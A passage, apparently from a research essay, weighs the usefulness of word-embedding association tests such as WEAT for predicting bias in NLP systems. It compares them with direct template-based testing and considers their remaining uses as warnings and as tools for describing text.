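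The most obvious advantage of a WEAT score is that anyone with the vectors and the word lists can compute it quickly, while a good test of a detector may require people to read tens of thousands of posts. But the time saved doesn't help if the score doesn't predict the system's bias. A developer could first check whether the score works for the task at hand, but in most cases the check takes more time than it saves. Katô and Miyao needed 45 versions of the vectors for each correlation, and at an hour and a quarter per coreference system, training them all takes about 56 hours. A developer with ten candidates could train and test every one in less than 13 hours. Both approaches need the same labelled test data, which the developer can reuse for each new version.

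Group labels can be hard to get because of privacy law or a lack of data. Embedding tests don't need them, but neither do tests that use templates or swapped names, which also test the system's decisions. The results of these tests are sensitive to wording, which is a reason to use many templates and report the spread of results rather than go back to testing embeddings.

Organisations that publish general-purpose vectors or models have a better argument for using association scores, because they can't test a system that nobody has built yet. The score can serve as a warning. If African-American names lie close to unpleasant words, a company that uses the vectors to screen job applications should include such names in its own tests. The warning is useful even if the score can't predict the size of the bias, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof that the vectors are safe. A probe can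 add a different warning by showing whether a later classifier could recover gender from the vectors. At this stage, output tests on some other task have the same limit as association scores, as the results for the writing tasks show.

Describing a body of text is the use of these tests that depends least on prediction. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models but still consider it a good tool for social science and for examining bias in human writing. The problems with word frequency and word lists remain, and training can exaggerate an association, as it did for "nurse" in the Wikipedia vectors. A researcher who only wants to know how often "nurse" appears near "she" can count the words directly.
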